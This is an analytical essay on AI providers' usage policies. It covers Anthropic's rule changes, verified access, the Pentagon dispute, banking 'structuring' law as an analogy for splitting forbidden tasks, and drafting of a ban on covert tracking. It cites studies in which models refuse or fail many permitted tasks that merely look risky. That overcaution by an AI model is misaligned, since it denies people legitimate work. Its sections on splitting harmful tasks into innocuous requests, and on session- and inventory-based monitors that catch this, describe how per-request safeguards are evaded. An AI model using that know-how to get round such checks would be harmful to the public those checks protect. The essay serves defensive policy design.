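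The section also forbids users from planting material that misrepresents its origin in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers, a practice that hardly mattered in 2023. An example is building ten apparently unrelated websites that all praise the same mattress. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, treats this as a new prohibition. The older bans on deception probably covered such a network already, but a marketer now has much less room to argue otherwise.

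The merger isn't complete. Clauses on impersonation still appear in the sections on disinformation, deceptive campaigns and elections, and they differ slightly. The disinformation section expressly permits clearly disclosed parody, but the deceptive-campaigns section doesn't. A satirical newspaper should still be safe, because the deceptive-campaigns section, the newer of the two, applies only to people who set out to mislead. But its editor would have to compare the two sections to be sure, and the merger was supposed to make that unnecessary.

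Anthropic also removed its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Read literally, the ban prohibited a council candidate from using a list of residents to write one letter to parents at a closing school and another to people on a street that floods. But a year earlier, the company had chosen to keep the ban when it relaxed its other political rules, and had described the remaining restrictions as a prohibition on "misleading or invasive" activity.

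The 2026 version covers misleading campaigns at length and mostly leaves invasive ones to the section on surveillance. That section bans targeting a person by monitoring their online activities without consent, including through previously collected data. A campaign that wrote to 100,000 voters based on their browsing histories could therefore still violate this ban, while one that used only the electoral roll and its own canvassing notes probably would not.

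Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, which found violations of the election rules in about 0.002% of conversations. If the percentage refers to the whole sample, that is about five conversations, too few to show much about what kinds of violations occur. The figures on political use also come from Claude.ai, the consumer app, whereas a professional influence operation might well use the developer platform. The analysis came out while the targeting ban was still in force, so the ban wasn't catching large numbers of users on Claude.ai. The analysis can't show how many campaigns went elsewhere because of the ban.

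### High-risk advice and physical actions

The 11 high-risk areas are law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to health care, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. The earlier version had seven broader categories. Each area now has a list of specific acts, so an employer can see that ranking job applicants and setting shifts both count as high-risk uses.

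In all 11 areas, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it, and the individual concerned must learn that AI was involved. Anthropic exempts general information and internal research that stops short of the recommendation itself. An agent doesn't need a lawyer's review to explain how eviction law works, but it does need one to advise a particular tenant on how to answer a notice.

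Some decisions that help the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full or granting a public benefit, need no human review. A partial payment still needs review. This exemption reduces over-inclusion by removing review where an error is least likely to hurt the person the rule protects. The insurer may lose money on a mistaken payment, but it chose to automate the decision.

Rijo notes that the high-risk list no longer includes automatically generated content for publication, which needed human review and disclosure under the previous version. A newspaper that publishes automated football reports, for example, no longer needs an editor to approve each one under these requirements. The bans on disinformation still apply, but they cover deceptive and misleading material, so they do little to replace an editor who would catch errors such as a wrong score.

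The requirements for machines are new. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do any of the following:

- move through space shared with people
- apply force that could injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body
- control safety systems
- run industrial processes

Someone qualified must be in a position to monitor the machine and halt it whenever necessary. If the connection drops, the machine has to shut down or remain in a condition that endangers nobody. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce limits such as those on speed, force and temperature. This requirement is easier to check than most clauses in usage policies, because an inspector can tell the model to exceed a limit and see whether the machine does.

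### An outcome list for biology

Anthropic's weapons section now bans modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" their lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures. The ban closely resembles the lists of outcomes in American biology policy and, like the 2026 federal policy, has no list of pathogens.

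The weapons section can also be read too broadly. Weakening a virus to make a vaccine "adjusts" its virulence, so a literal reading would forbid some of the work that protects people from disease. The section's heading concerns weapons, which suggests a narrower reading. The computer-security section addresses its equivalent problem by explicitly permitting research on systems the user owns or has permission to test, much as negotiators exempted vulnerability disclosure when they fixed the intrusion-software control. The weapons section has no such exception for medical research.

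### Acting on suspicion

In 2023 Anthropic could act if it "discovered" a violation, and in 2025 if it "learned" of one. Under the current wording, it may act if "we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy", with responses ranging from a warning to termination. Rijo points out that warnings and limits on use are additions to the 2025 text, although the 2023 version also included warnings.

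There is a reasonable case for the lower threshold, because a provider seldom sees what happens after its agent sends an email or writes a program. If it had to be certain of a breach, it would often act too late or not at all. Google's help page refers to confirmed violations, and OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary. Anthropic's threshold is the lowest of the three as written, though the wording doesn't show how much evidence its staff require in practice.

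The drawback is that Anthropic hasn't tied the severity of its response to the strength of the evidence, so it can close an account on the same suspicion that would justify a warning. It was already making a fair number of mistakes before the new wording applied, overturning about one in ten of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. An exporter who sees a red flag must ask questions before deciding whether to ship. A provider could likewise warn or limit a user on suspicion, ask for an explanation, and close the account only on stronger evidence or in an emergency.

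The policy protects users better when automatic filters block their requests, because encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000. A developer whose agent makes 10,000 harmless requests a month would be wrongly blocked about five times. If each block counted as a violation, honest customers would appear to be worse offenders the more requests they made. The policy's wording lets Anthropic set its filters cautiously without treating everyone they block as a suspect. A block can still count as evidence of a violation alongside other evidence.

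Anthropic also makes users responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including when an agent acts through a browser or another connected system. Cornelißen observes that users cannot excuse a violation by saying the agent acted on its own initiative. This gives businesses a reason to supervise their agents, but it fits poorly with enforcement on suspicion, because a small firm could lose its access over a step that it never requested and that Anthropic's own model chose.

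### Access by user

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program change which filters apply to a user, but the policy's text doesn't exempt their members from any prohibition. This works well in cybersecurity, because the policy already permits authorised testing and verification only removes a filter that hindered it. The position is less clear in biology, where a verified vaccine researcher may get answers that the filter would otherwise have blocked, even though the literal ban on adjusting virulence still applies.

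The company has taken the same approach to whole models. According to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Two users who send the same request about a software flaw can therefore get different results, depending on who they are.

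Approval works like an export licence, allowing its holder to do something that remains off limits to others. The Commerce Department made a similar distinction in June 2026, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos before it lifted its order on Anthropic's models.

But a licence usually covers particular goods going to a particular customer for a stated end use, whereas access to a model covers whatever uses the organisation's staff come up with. The provider can compensate by monitoring how they use the model and withdrawing access within minutes, which an exporter can't do once it has delivered a reactor. OpenAI's exceptions are closer to licences because it grants them for a particular use.

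An AI company reviewing applicants is also in a different position from a licensing officer. The officer applies public regulations and consults other agencies, including ones with access to intelligence. The company sets its own eligibility criteria, earns money from the customers it approves and may know little about them beyond what they submit. A laboratory it refuses can apply to a competitor, whereas exporters in the same country all face the same licensing authority. Verified access is still much better than one set of filters for everyone, which would be either too strict for a hospital's security team or too loose for a stranger.

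### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to make Claude available for all lawful uses, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a step that can restrict its role in military procurement.

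Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February statement that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values and that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. The department replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

The case for "all lawful uses" is that elected officials and courts should decide what the military may do. A commander also can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might decide partway through that "mass" surveillance has begun. On the other side, the law may permit things the public would call surveillance. Amodei's example was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant.

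Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for protected speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute. Neither interim ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

The two sides disagreed about who would decide whether a particular use was excluded, though neither claimed to want the excluded uses. Under its current policy, Anthropic may tailor restrictions for some government customers if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". OpenAI also reviews national-security uses itself, and its principles restrict mass domestic surveillance and require human judgement over the use of force. A contract could instead name someone else to settle disputed cases, set a deadline for the decision, and specify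 whether the use may continue in the meantime.

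## Splitting a forbidden task into permitted parts

The clauses in company policies mostly describe complete acts, such as compiling a dossier or designing a weapon, but the filters that enforce them often judge one request at a time. A more accurate filter won't stop users from splitting up a forbidden task, because each request may be acceptable on its own. To cover harm that arises only from the combination, a rule has to apply to requests taken together, and its drafter has to decide whose requests to combine and over what period.

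Suppose a provider pauses an agent for human review whenever one task would collect more than 100 home addresses. A user who wants 5,000 can ask for 100 at a time, but the provider can catch this by counting addresses per account and per month. Adding up the parts is much harder when they differ in kind, because a translation and a spreadsheet have no common unit. American banking law has covered the easier case, in which every part is an amount of dollars, for decades.

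### The $10,000 cash report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations require American banks to report to the Treasury any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Depositing that much cash is legal, and the report only gives investigators a lead. In testimony to Congress, the Department of Justice (2018) defended the reports as useful in criminal, tax and counter-terrorism work.

A customer could easily avoid a rule about single deposits by splitting a large one. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must therefore treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The drafter of a similar clause for AI agents would also have to decide whose requests to combine, over what period, above what threshold, and whether the clause applies only when the connection between them is known.

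| Choice | Bank rule | Options for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Whose activity to add | Anyone the bank knows to be the same person, or acting for them | One account, or accounts that seem to be linked |
| Over what period | One business day, with weekend deposits counted on the next one | A session, a month or the life of the account |
| Across which places | All the bank's domestic branches | All the provider's products |

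If a bank must report only customers who deposit more than $10,000 in cash there in one day, a customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday triggers no report. Neither does one who splits the $18,000 evenly between two banks on the same day. Adding up deposits over a longer period would catch the first customer, but it would also catch a café that takes $1,500 in cash every day and passes $10,000 within a week.

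### The offence of splitting deposits

Congress dealt with these gaps in 1986 by making it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report, a practice lawyers call structuring. Until then, several federal appeals courts had not treated structuring as a crime, according to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, part of a manual for prosecutors.

The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who structures, helps to structure or attempts to structure a transaction with one or more banks "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The offender's purpose defines the offence, which has neither the one-day limit nor the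 one-bank limit of the aggregation clause.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a person had to know to be convicted. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, but not a payment by cashier's cheque. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Banks also have to report large cash payments, so he bought a cheque for less than $10,000 from each of several banks. The government never claimed that the cash came from crime.

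A jury convicted Ratzlaf after the judge told it that the government didn't have to prove he knew structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 5–4, because the penalty then applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". Her example was a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might split deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

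Ginsburg also cited an 1862 law that taxed cheques of $20 or more. The Court had accepted more than a century earlier that someone who owed $20 could lawfully avoid the tax by paying with two $10 cheques. The Treasury had proposed requiring banks to tell cash customers about the ban on structuring, but it withdrew the proposal in 1989.

Agents had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence, effective September 1994. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to avoid it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. Ginsburg's business owner would therefore now be committing a crime, even if she earned all her money legally and paid her taxes.

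### Seizures from lawful businesses

Investigators later used the law against many people like her. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, examined investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized assets mainly for structuring. The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of them (91%), they found no sign of an illegal source or of any illegal activity other than the alleged structuring and, in 21 cases, tax violations that the IRS had identified. Businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations accounted for 210 of the 252. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 cases with no identified tax violations.

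The IRS mostly based the seizures on deposit patterns, and usually interviewed the owners only afterwards. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, but in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered them. Only one of the 252 owners took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had filed its claim too late. Financial incentives may have contributed, since other agencies that took part in an investigation could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds.

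In October 2014, the IRS said it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. From June 2016, the IRS also sent owners roughly 1,861 letters about asking for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit.

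Congress put a similar limit into law in 2019. The IRS can now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. Congress restricted seizure, the harshest quick response, but splitting legally obtained money to avoid a report is still an offence.

Officials have also tried to reduce the number of reports about innocent customers. Banks must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a customer designed them to avoid the cash report, as the law firm Davis Polk (2025) explains. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve and other regulators confirmed that deposits close to $10,000 don't require such a report unless the bank has some information that the customer meant to avoid reporting.

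The threshold has also not risen with inflation. It was already $10,000 when Ratzlaf visited the banks in 1988, so it now affects many smaller businesses. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury was also considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known its customer.

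### Components, kits and evasion in export law

American export rules also have an aggregation clause. One licence exception lets exporters send low-value shipments of certain listed goods without a licence. The value limit applies to the whole order, and an exporter may not split a larger order to fit under it. The rules also cap a year's exports to one recipient at 12 times the limit for each list entry, so repeated small orders eventually need a licence.

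Value is as easy to add up as cash, but it is harder to tell when a set of parts makes a weapon. Control lists therefore define some parts by what they are designed to become. One entry covers equipment specially designed to turn a crewed aircraft into a drone, so an exporter can't avoid the control on drones by selling a conversion kit. Another covers electronic assemblies specially designed to combine processors into a computer above the speed limit. That entry partly addresses the problem of linked computers, but it doesn't cover ordinary machines connected with ordinary cables.

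An exporter can also hide a listed part inside an unlisted product. Under the general notes to its list, the EU controls such a product if the listed part is its principal element and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. American rules generally allow a machine's normal parts to be exported with it without separate licences, unless the exporter put them there to evade a licence requirement.

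The American regulations also prohibit any transaction or other action taken with intent to evade them. Like the structuring offence, this covers methods that the drafters didn't foresee. But deliberately staying below a limit is not always unlawful. Nvidia openly designed the A800 chip to fall outside the 2022 controls, and the government responded by changing the controls. Similarly, a buyer who orders four 80-litre reactors is buying vessels that the list entry doesn't cover. A lie about their destination would be much better evidence of evasion than their size.

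### Judging sessions and accounts instead of requests

Research on AI models has found that checks on single requests often miss tasks that are split across several. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a state-linked cyber-espionage campaign that relied on splitting up work this way. Providers can respond by judging requests together, for example across a session, an account or a group of linked accounts.

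*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to consider requests together. It scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A standard safety filter that judged each request separately scored only 0.60 on divided tasks. Training the filter on examples of divided tasks raised its score to 0.76.

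The team then had the detector keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious-looking requests, from histories of 10 to 400, and a model judged them together. This raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but the retrained filter's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A longer record apparently helps most when the model reading it can work out how the requests relate to each other. The method adds fairly little overhead because it stores few requests and needs only one more model call. But false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's activity.

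In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tracked which attack components each user had obtained from an AI. Experts first listed the components needed for each kind of attack. After each session, a model examined only the AI's output, ignoring the user's stated reasons, and marked which components it had supplied. The system added these to the user's inventory and flagged the user once the inventory contained a set share of any attack's components. With a threshold of half, for example, it would flag a user who had obtained four of an attack's eight components. Repeated requests for the same component would count only once.

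They tested this against two other detectors on 336 scenarios.

| What the detector judged | Share of malicious cases caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The user's inventory of components | 75.0% | About 95% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. In this test, the inventory did only slightly better than the selection of messages, though its performance dropped less when the record contained many duplicates.

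Such an inventory is itself a control list, with the same weaknesses. It misses any attack that no expert has broken into components, and somebody has to update it as methods change. The experiment covered only two kinds of harm and assumed that each person used one account. Isak and Dressman suggest that providers could link accounts through payment details, devices, login credentials or internet addresses, but left testing this to future work. Linking accounts this way also groups different people together by mistake, since a family may share a bank card and a whole university may share an internet address.

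### One million accounts and 100 malicious users

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's one million accounts are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent accounts.

- Malicious accounts flagged: 90% of 100, or 90.
- Innocent accounts flagged: 1% of 999,900, or 9,999.
- Flags that are correct: 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

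If the provider closed every flagged account, it would close about 111 innocent ones for each malicious one. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take staff almost 1,700 hours.

The 95% accuracy in the table above is consistent with this. The percentages fit a test with 168 malicious and 168 innocent cases, in which the inventory wrongly flagged six innocent ones, about 3.6%. With the same error rates, a provider with a million accounts would catch 75 of its 100 malicious users and wrongly flag about 36,000 others. The 3.6% rate is very uncertain because it is based on only six mistakes, but it would have to be far lower for most flags to be correct.

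In the first example, raising detection from 90% to 100% would add ten correct flags, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 wrong ones. A provider that wants to reduce harm to its customers should therefore usually reduce false alarms first. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, however, the ten missed users may matter more than the extra reviews.

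A second check can help a great deal. If it also catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, 81 malicious accounts and about 100 innocent ones remain flagged. Almost half of those flags are correct, and a person can review all 181 in a few days. But a second model that reads the same messages will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, so the second check needs new evidence, such as the user's explanation or proof of their job. The IRS could also have asked for explanations early, but it usually asked only after it had taken the money.

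### Privacy and how long to keep records

A provider can't connect a request to earlier ones if it has deleted their records. If it keeps records for 30 days, it will miss a project whose parts are two months apart. Keeping records longer exposes innocent users to leaks, court orders and curious employees, and some business customers pay for services on the condition that the provider keeps no record of their requests.

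The provider can reduce the exposure by keeping only an inventory of components, which takes up far less space than the conversations behind it and reveals nothing about most of what a person discussed. But if the provider has deleted the conversations, a reviewer can't check whether the system marked them correctly, and the user can't cite them in an appeal. The inventory is also sensitive, since a leaked record might list a named chemistry teacher as having obtained half the components of a bomb.

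Records that never expire cause mistakes too. Suppose an attack has eight components, and an innocent user has an independent 1% chance each month of obtaining each one for an unrelated reason. After one year, about 0.8% of innocent users will have at least four components. After five years, 53% will. The bank rule avoids this by starting again every business day. A day is too short for most agent projects, but entries in an inventory should still expire, perhaps later for mass-casualty weapons than for fraud.

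Providers need to treat shared accounts separately. A company that builds a product on a provider's model may send requests from thousands of customers through one account, and combining those requests would make the company look alarming. The provider could ask for an anonymous identifier for each customer, to separate their activity without learning their names. This would fit better with the European Commission's warning against "general monitoring" than keeping every conversation under a name, though the provider would still examine many innocent people's work.

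### Work spread over several providers

The bank aggregation clause applies only within one bank, and the same limit would apply to an AI provider. If a user divides a project among three companies, each has only a third of the evidence, and no company has a record of what the user does with a downloaded model. Isak and Dressman kept each attack within one family of models and expect that attacks spread across several families would be harder to stop.

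All cash reports go to the Treasury, and investigators can demand records from every bank a suspect used, so they can connect the suspect's separate transactions afterwards. AI companies have no equivalent central office. They could exchange information about customers directly, but if one provider's detector wrongly flagged 9,999 people and the provider shared their names, all the others might start treating those people as dangerous.

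Under a narrower arrangement, companies would share only cases that a human reviewer had confirmed, and only for a few severe harms, and users would have a way to correct mistakes. This would do little against a project that never looked suspicious to any one company. The evidence may appear only when the user tries to buy materials or attacks a computer, which a supplier or the computer's owner is better placed to notice.

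### Whether splitting should be a breach in itself

A policy could copy the structuring law and forbid users from dividing a task to avoid a rule. A provider could then act once it had evidence of that purpose, without waiting for the user to obtain the last part. The clause would also make clear to users that the provider may consider their requests together.

But splitting is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing with agents than with cash. Programmers divide large projects into small tasks because that makes mistakes easier to find, and agents often divide work among other agents without the user asking. A provider can therefore infer almost nothing about a user's purpose from a pattern of small requests, and closing accounts because of the pattern alone would repeat the IRS's mistake with far more people.

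A usage policy also has less need for a separate offence. Congress needed one because depositing $100,000 in cash is legal and the customer has no duty to report it, so without that offence Ratzlaf would have broken no rule. But a user who builds a weapon in 20 steps has already breached the ban on building weapons. The policy only has to state that a forbidden use remains forbidden however the user divides it, and that the provider may judge related requests together, including those from linked accounts.

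A policy should have a separate clause on splitting where it sets a threshold for review instead of a ban, as in the example of the 100 home addresses. Collecting 5,000 addresses might be acceptable for a charity with its members' consent, so a user who splits the task to avoid review may not have broken any other rule. The clause should apply only to people who knew about the review and meant to avoid it. The provider can make this easier to prove by telling users about the threshold when they approach it, much as the Treasury once proposed that banks do.

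The penalty should also depend on what the user was hiding. Someone who split up harmless work to avoid review could get a warning and have to submit the whole project for review. The provider could reserve account closure for people who split a task to conceal a forbidden use. Congress placed a similar condition on IRS seizures in 2019.

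## One prohibited use drafted in four ways

Covert tracking is a good test of these drafting choices because the same searches can find a missing brother or a former partner in hiding. A provider could ban it by technique, purpose or outcome, or write a longer clause that combines several elements.

### The four drafts

- Technique: "Do not use the agent to collect information about a person's location or account activity."
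- Purpose: "Do not use the agent to stalk, harass or intimidate anyone."
- Outcome: "Do not use the agent to gather information about a person if this could cause that person serious harm."
- Combined: "Do not use the agent to find out where a person lives or goes, or to monitor their accounts, without their consent, if you know or ignore clear signs that they would object. This does not forbid searches for missing people whose results go to the police, journalism about how public officials do their jobs, or security checks authorised by the account's owner. We judge related requests together, including those from linked accounts. We will review this clause by 1 December 2027."

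The combined draft takes its knowledge standard from export control, its protected activities from the amended intrusion-software entry, and its sentence on related requests from banking law.

A real clause in Anthropic's guidance on agents falls between the technique draft and the combined one. It bans monitoring or tracking people's online activities, behaviours or movements "without notification or consent". Read alone, the clause requires only one of the two, so it doesn't cover a controlling husband who tracks his wife's phone and tells her so, although other parts of the company's policy may.

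### Twelve invented requests

Suppose the provider sees each request and the user's stated reason but can't check the reason. It judges each request separately, except under the combined draft. "Location" includes a home address, and "serious harm" means injury, prison or the loss of a livelihood. The first six requests in the table are legitimate and the last six are harmful. Bold marks the errors.

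| Request | Technique | Purpose | Outcome | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman searches public posts for her missing brother and sends any sightings to the police | **Stops** | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A journalist compares a minister's travel records with a lobbyist's events | **Stops** | Allows | **Stops** | Allows |
| A security team, with the company's permission, reviews logins to a colleague's work account after a break-in | **Stops** | Allows | Allows | Allows |
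| A hiker has the agent follow her own phone and alert her husband if she stops moving | **Stops** | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A woman with a court protection order checks whether her violent ex-husband's posts place him near her | **Stops** | Allows | **Stops** | **Stops** |
| A recruiter confirms a candidate's degree with his written agreement | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A man wants his former partner's whereabouts each evening so that he can frighten her | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
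| A man wants the address of a former partner who moved and changed her number, "to return some books" | Stops | **Allows** | Stops | Stops |
| A man has the agent read his girlfriend's email, using a password he found, to see if she is faithful | Stops | **Allows** | **Allows** | Stops |
| A manager identifies staff in photographs of a private union meeting, "to plan shifts" | Stops | **Allows** | Stops | Stops |
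| A man mentions that a woman has blocked him, then asks over two weeks where she exercises, eats and walks her dog | Stops | **Allows** | **Allows** | Stops |
| A stalker posing as a school-reunion organiser asks for a woman's address | Stops | **Allows** | **Allows** | **Allows** |
| Legitimate requests wrongly caught | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful requests wrongly missed | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

These requests are illustrative, and the counts don't measure real traffic. Reasonable readers would also change a few of the cells. The combined draft has an advantage because its exceptions match three of the legitimate requests. It would wrongly stop a law firm looking for a defendant who is avoiding court papers, because none of its exceptions covers that. The technique draft also missed nothing partly by luck. If the man the woman had blocked had asked only for her gym's timetable, the draft would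 have allowed it, because a timetable isn't a person's location.

The purpose draft does badly mainly because users don't announce bad purposes. If the provider knew what every user intended, this draft would also stop the fake reunion organiser, the man with the books and the man whom the woman blocked, assuming all three are stalking their targets. It would still miss the man reading his girlfriend's email, who wants only to know whether she is faithful. To stop him, a draft has to name the conduct and the lack of consent.

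The outcome draft stops the journalist because the minister might lose his job. It also stops the woman with the protection order because her ex-husband might go to prison for breaching it. Both harms are serious but may be deserved. A drafter could write "unjustified serious harm", but the enforcer would then have to decide which harms are justified.

The sentence on related requests changes one result. The man reveals on the first day that the woman has blocked him, but his later questions about gyms and cafés show no sign of trouble. The provider can stop them only if it is allowed to use what he said earlier.

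The combined draft's worst error is that it forbids the use by the woman with the protection order, because her ex-husband would certainly object and no exception covers her. The provider could add an exception and ask for a copy of the order, but every addition gives the enforcer something else to check.

### What the errors cost

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. To compare drafts properly, a provider has to estimate how often each kind of error happens and what it costs:

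Total cost = (legitimate requests × false-alarm rate × cost of a wrong refusal) + (harmful requests × miss rate × cost of a miss)

The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that the clause stops, and the miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. We can't estimate these rates from the 12 requests because most of them are deliberately difficult, so the table below uses invented rates.

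For covert tracking, a common and moderate harm, suppose a provider receives one million legitimate requests and 1,000 harmful ones. Wrongly refusing a legitimate request costs $10, mostly in lost time, and missing a harmful one costs $5,000. For help with a biological weapon, a rare and catastrophic harm, suppose there are 100,000 legitimate requests and two harmful ones. A wrong refusal costs $100 because it delays research, and a miss costs $100 million on average, which reflects a small chance of a far larger loss. The weapons clauses take the same four forms and have the same error rates as the tracking clauses.

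| Draft | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost for tracking | Cost for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | 10% | 10% | $1.5 million | $21 million |
| Purpose | 0.1% | 70% | $3.5 million | $140 million |
| Outcome | 3% | 50% | $2.8 million | $100 million |
| Combined | 1% | 20% | $1.1 million | $40 million |

The combined draft costs least for tracking, but the technique draft costs least for weapons. At these rates, switching from the combined draft to the technique draft adds nine wrong refusals per 100 legitimate requests and removes ten misses per 100 harmful ones. The switch is well worth making when a miss costs $100 million, but not when a miss costs $5,000 and one request in a thousand is harmful. For a minor nuisance, where a miss costs only $100, the purpose draft would be cheapest, at $80,000 compared with $120,000 for the combined draft.

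The answer also depends on how common harmful requests are, which a provider may not know. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. That figure covers everything from pornography to threats, so it is weak evidence about tracking requests. But if 2.7% of the million or so tracking requests were harmful and every other number stayed the same, the technique draft would cost about $14 million and the combined draft $27 million.

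A provider can reduce the cost of false alarms by asking a question before refusing. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. If a question costs a legitimate user $1 instead of $10, the technique draft's total for tracking falls to $600,000, which is lower than the combined draft's total even if the combined draft also starts with a question. A broad description of a technique may therefore be more useful as a reason to ask than as a ban. This assumes that questions expose as many harmful users as refusals would have stopped, but a stalker with a prepared story would not be exposed.

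The formula assigns the same average loss of $10 to every wrong refusal. Most people who get one lose a few minutes, but the woman with the protection order may lose a warning that she needs.

### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Measured rates of wrongful refusal range from zero to well over half, largely because researchers test models on very different requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests that used single requests, in seven languages, on sensitive subjects that are appropriate to answer. The company's recent models refused between 0% and 1.54% of them, depending on the model and on whether the test used the consumer app or direct access for developers.

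In Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, the permitted tasks were harder to recognise.

One study took 1,000 harmful tasks for agents and created three variants of each, using the same tools: a forbidden task that looks routine, a permitted task that looks risky, and an ordinary permitted task. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%. Some tasks were left incomplete because of ordinary mistakes, not refusals. Still, in 16 of the 17 set-ups tested, the most common failure within a matched pair was handling the forbidden task correctly but failing the permitted one.

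The request from the woman with the protection order is like those permitted tasks, because it looks like a stalker's. A provider that tested its clause only on easy requests could report a false-alarm rate near zero and still refuse most people in her position.

We can learn little from a refusal rate alone, as an example from biology shows. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, arranged in matched sets of three. The task stayed the same within each set, but the protein came from a human, a dangerous pathogen, or a source such as a toxin or an organism on the US government's register. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, and three models refused more than half of the prompts about harmless human proteins.

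To measure discrimination, Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the most sensitive ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 out of a possible 1, although it ranked only seventh in total refusals. The score counts refusing the sensitive prompts as a success, which is debatable because those prompts also described legitimate research.

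Misses can be the larger problem for tracking. When Mythos 5.1 had tools for operating a computer, it failed to refuse about 14% of 112 malicious tasks, some of which involved surveillance. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. In longer conversations, the model also did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

The company accepts more false alarms where it expects greater harm. It gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and it acknowledges that the filters will block some harmless work. The formula leads to the same choice when missing a harmful use would do enough damage.

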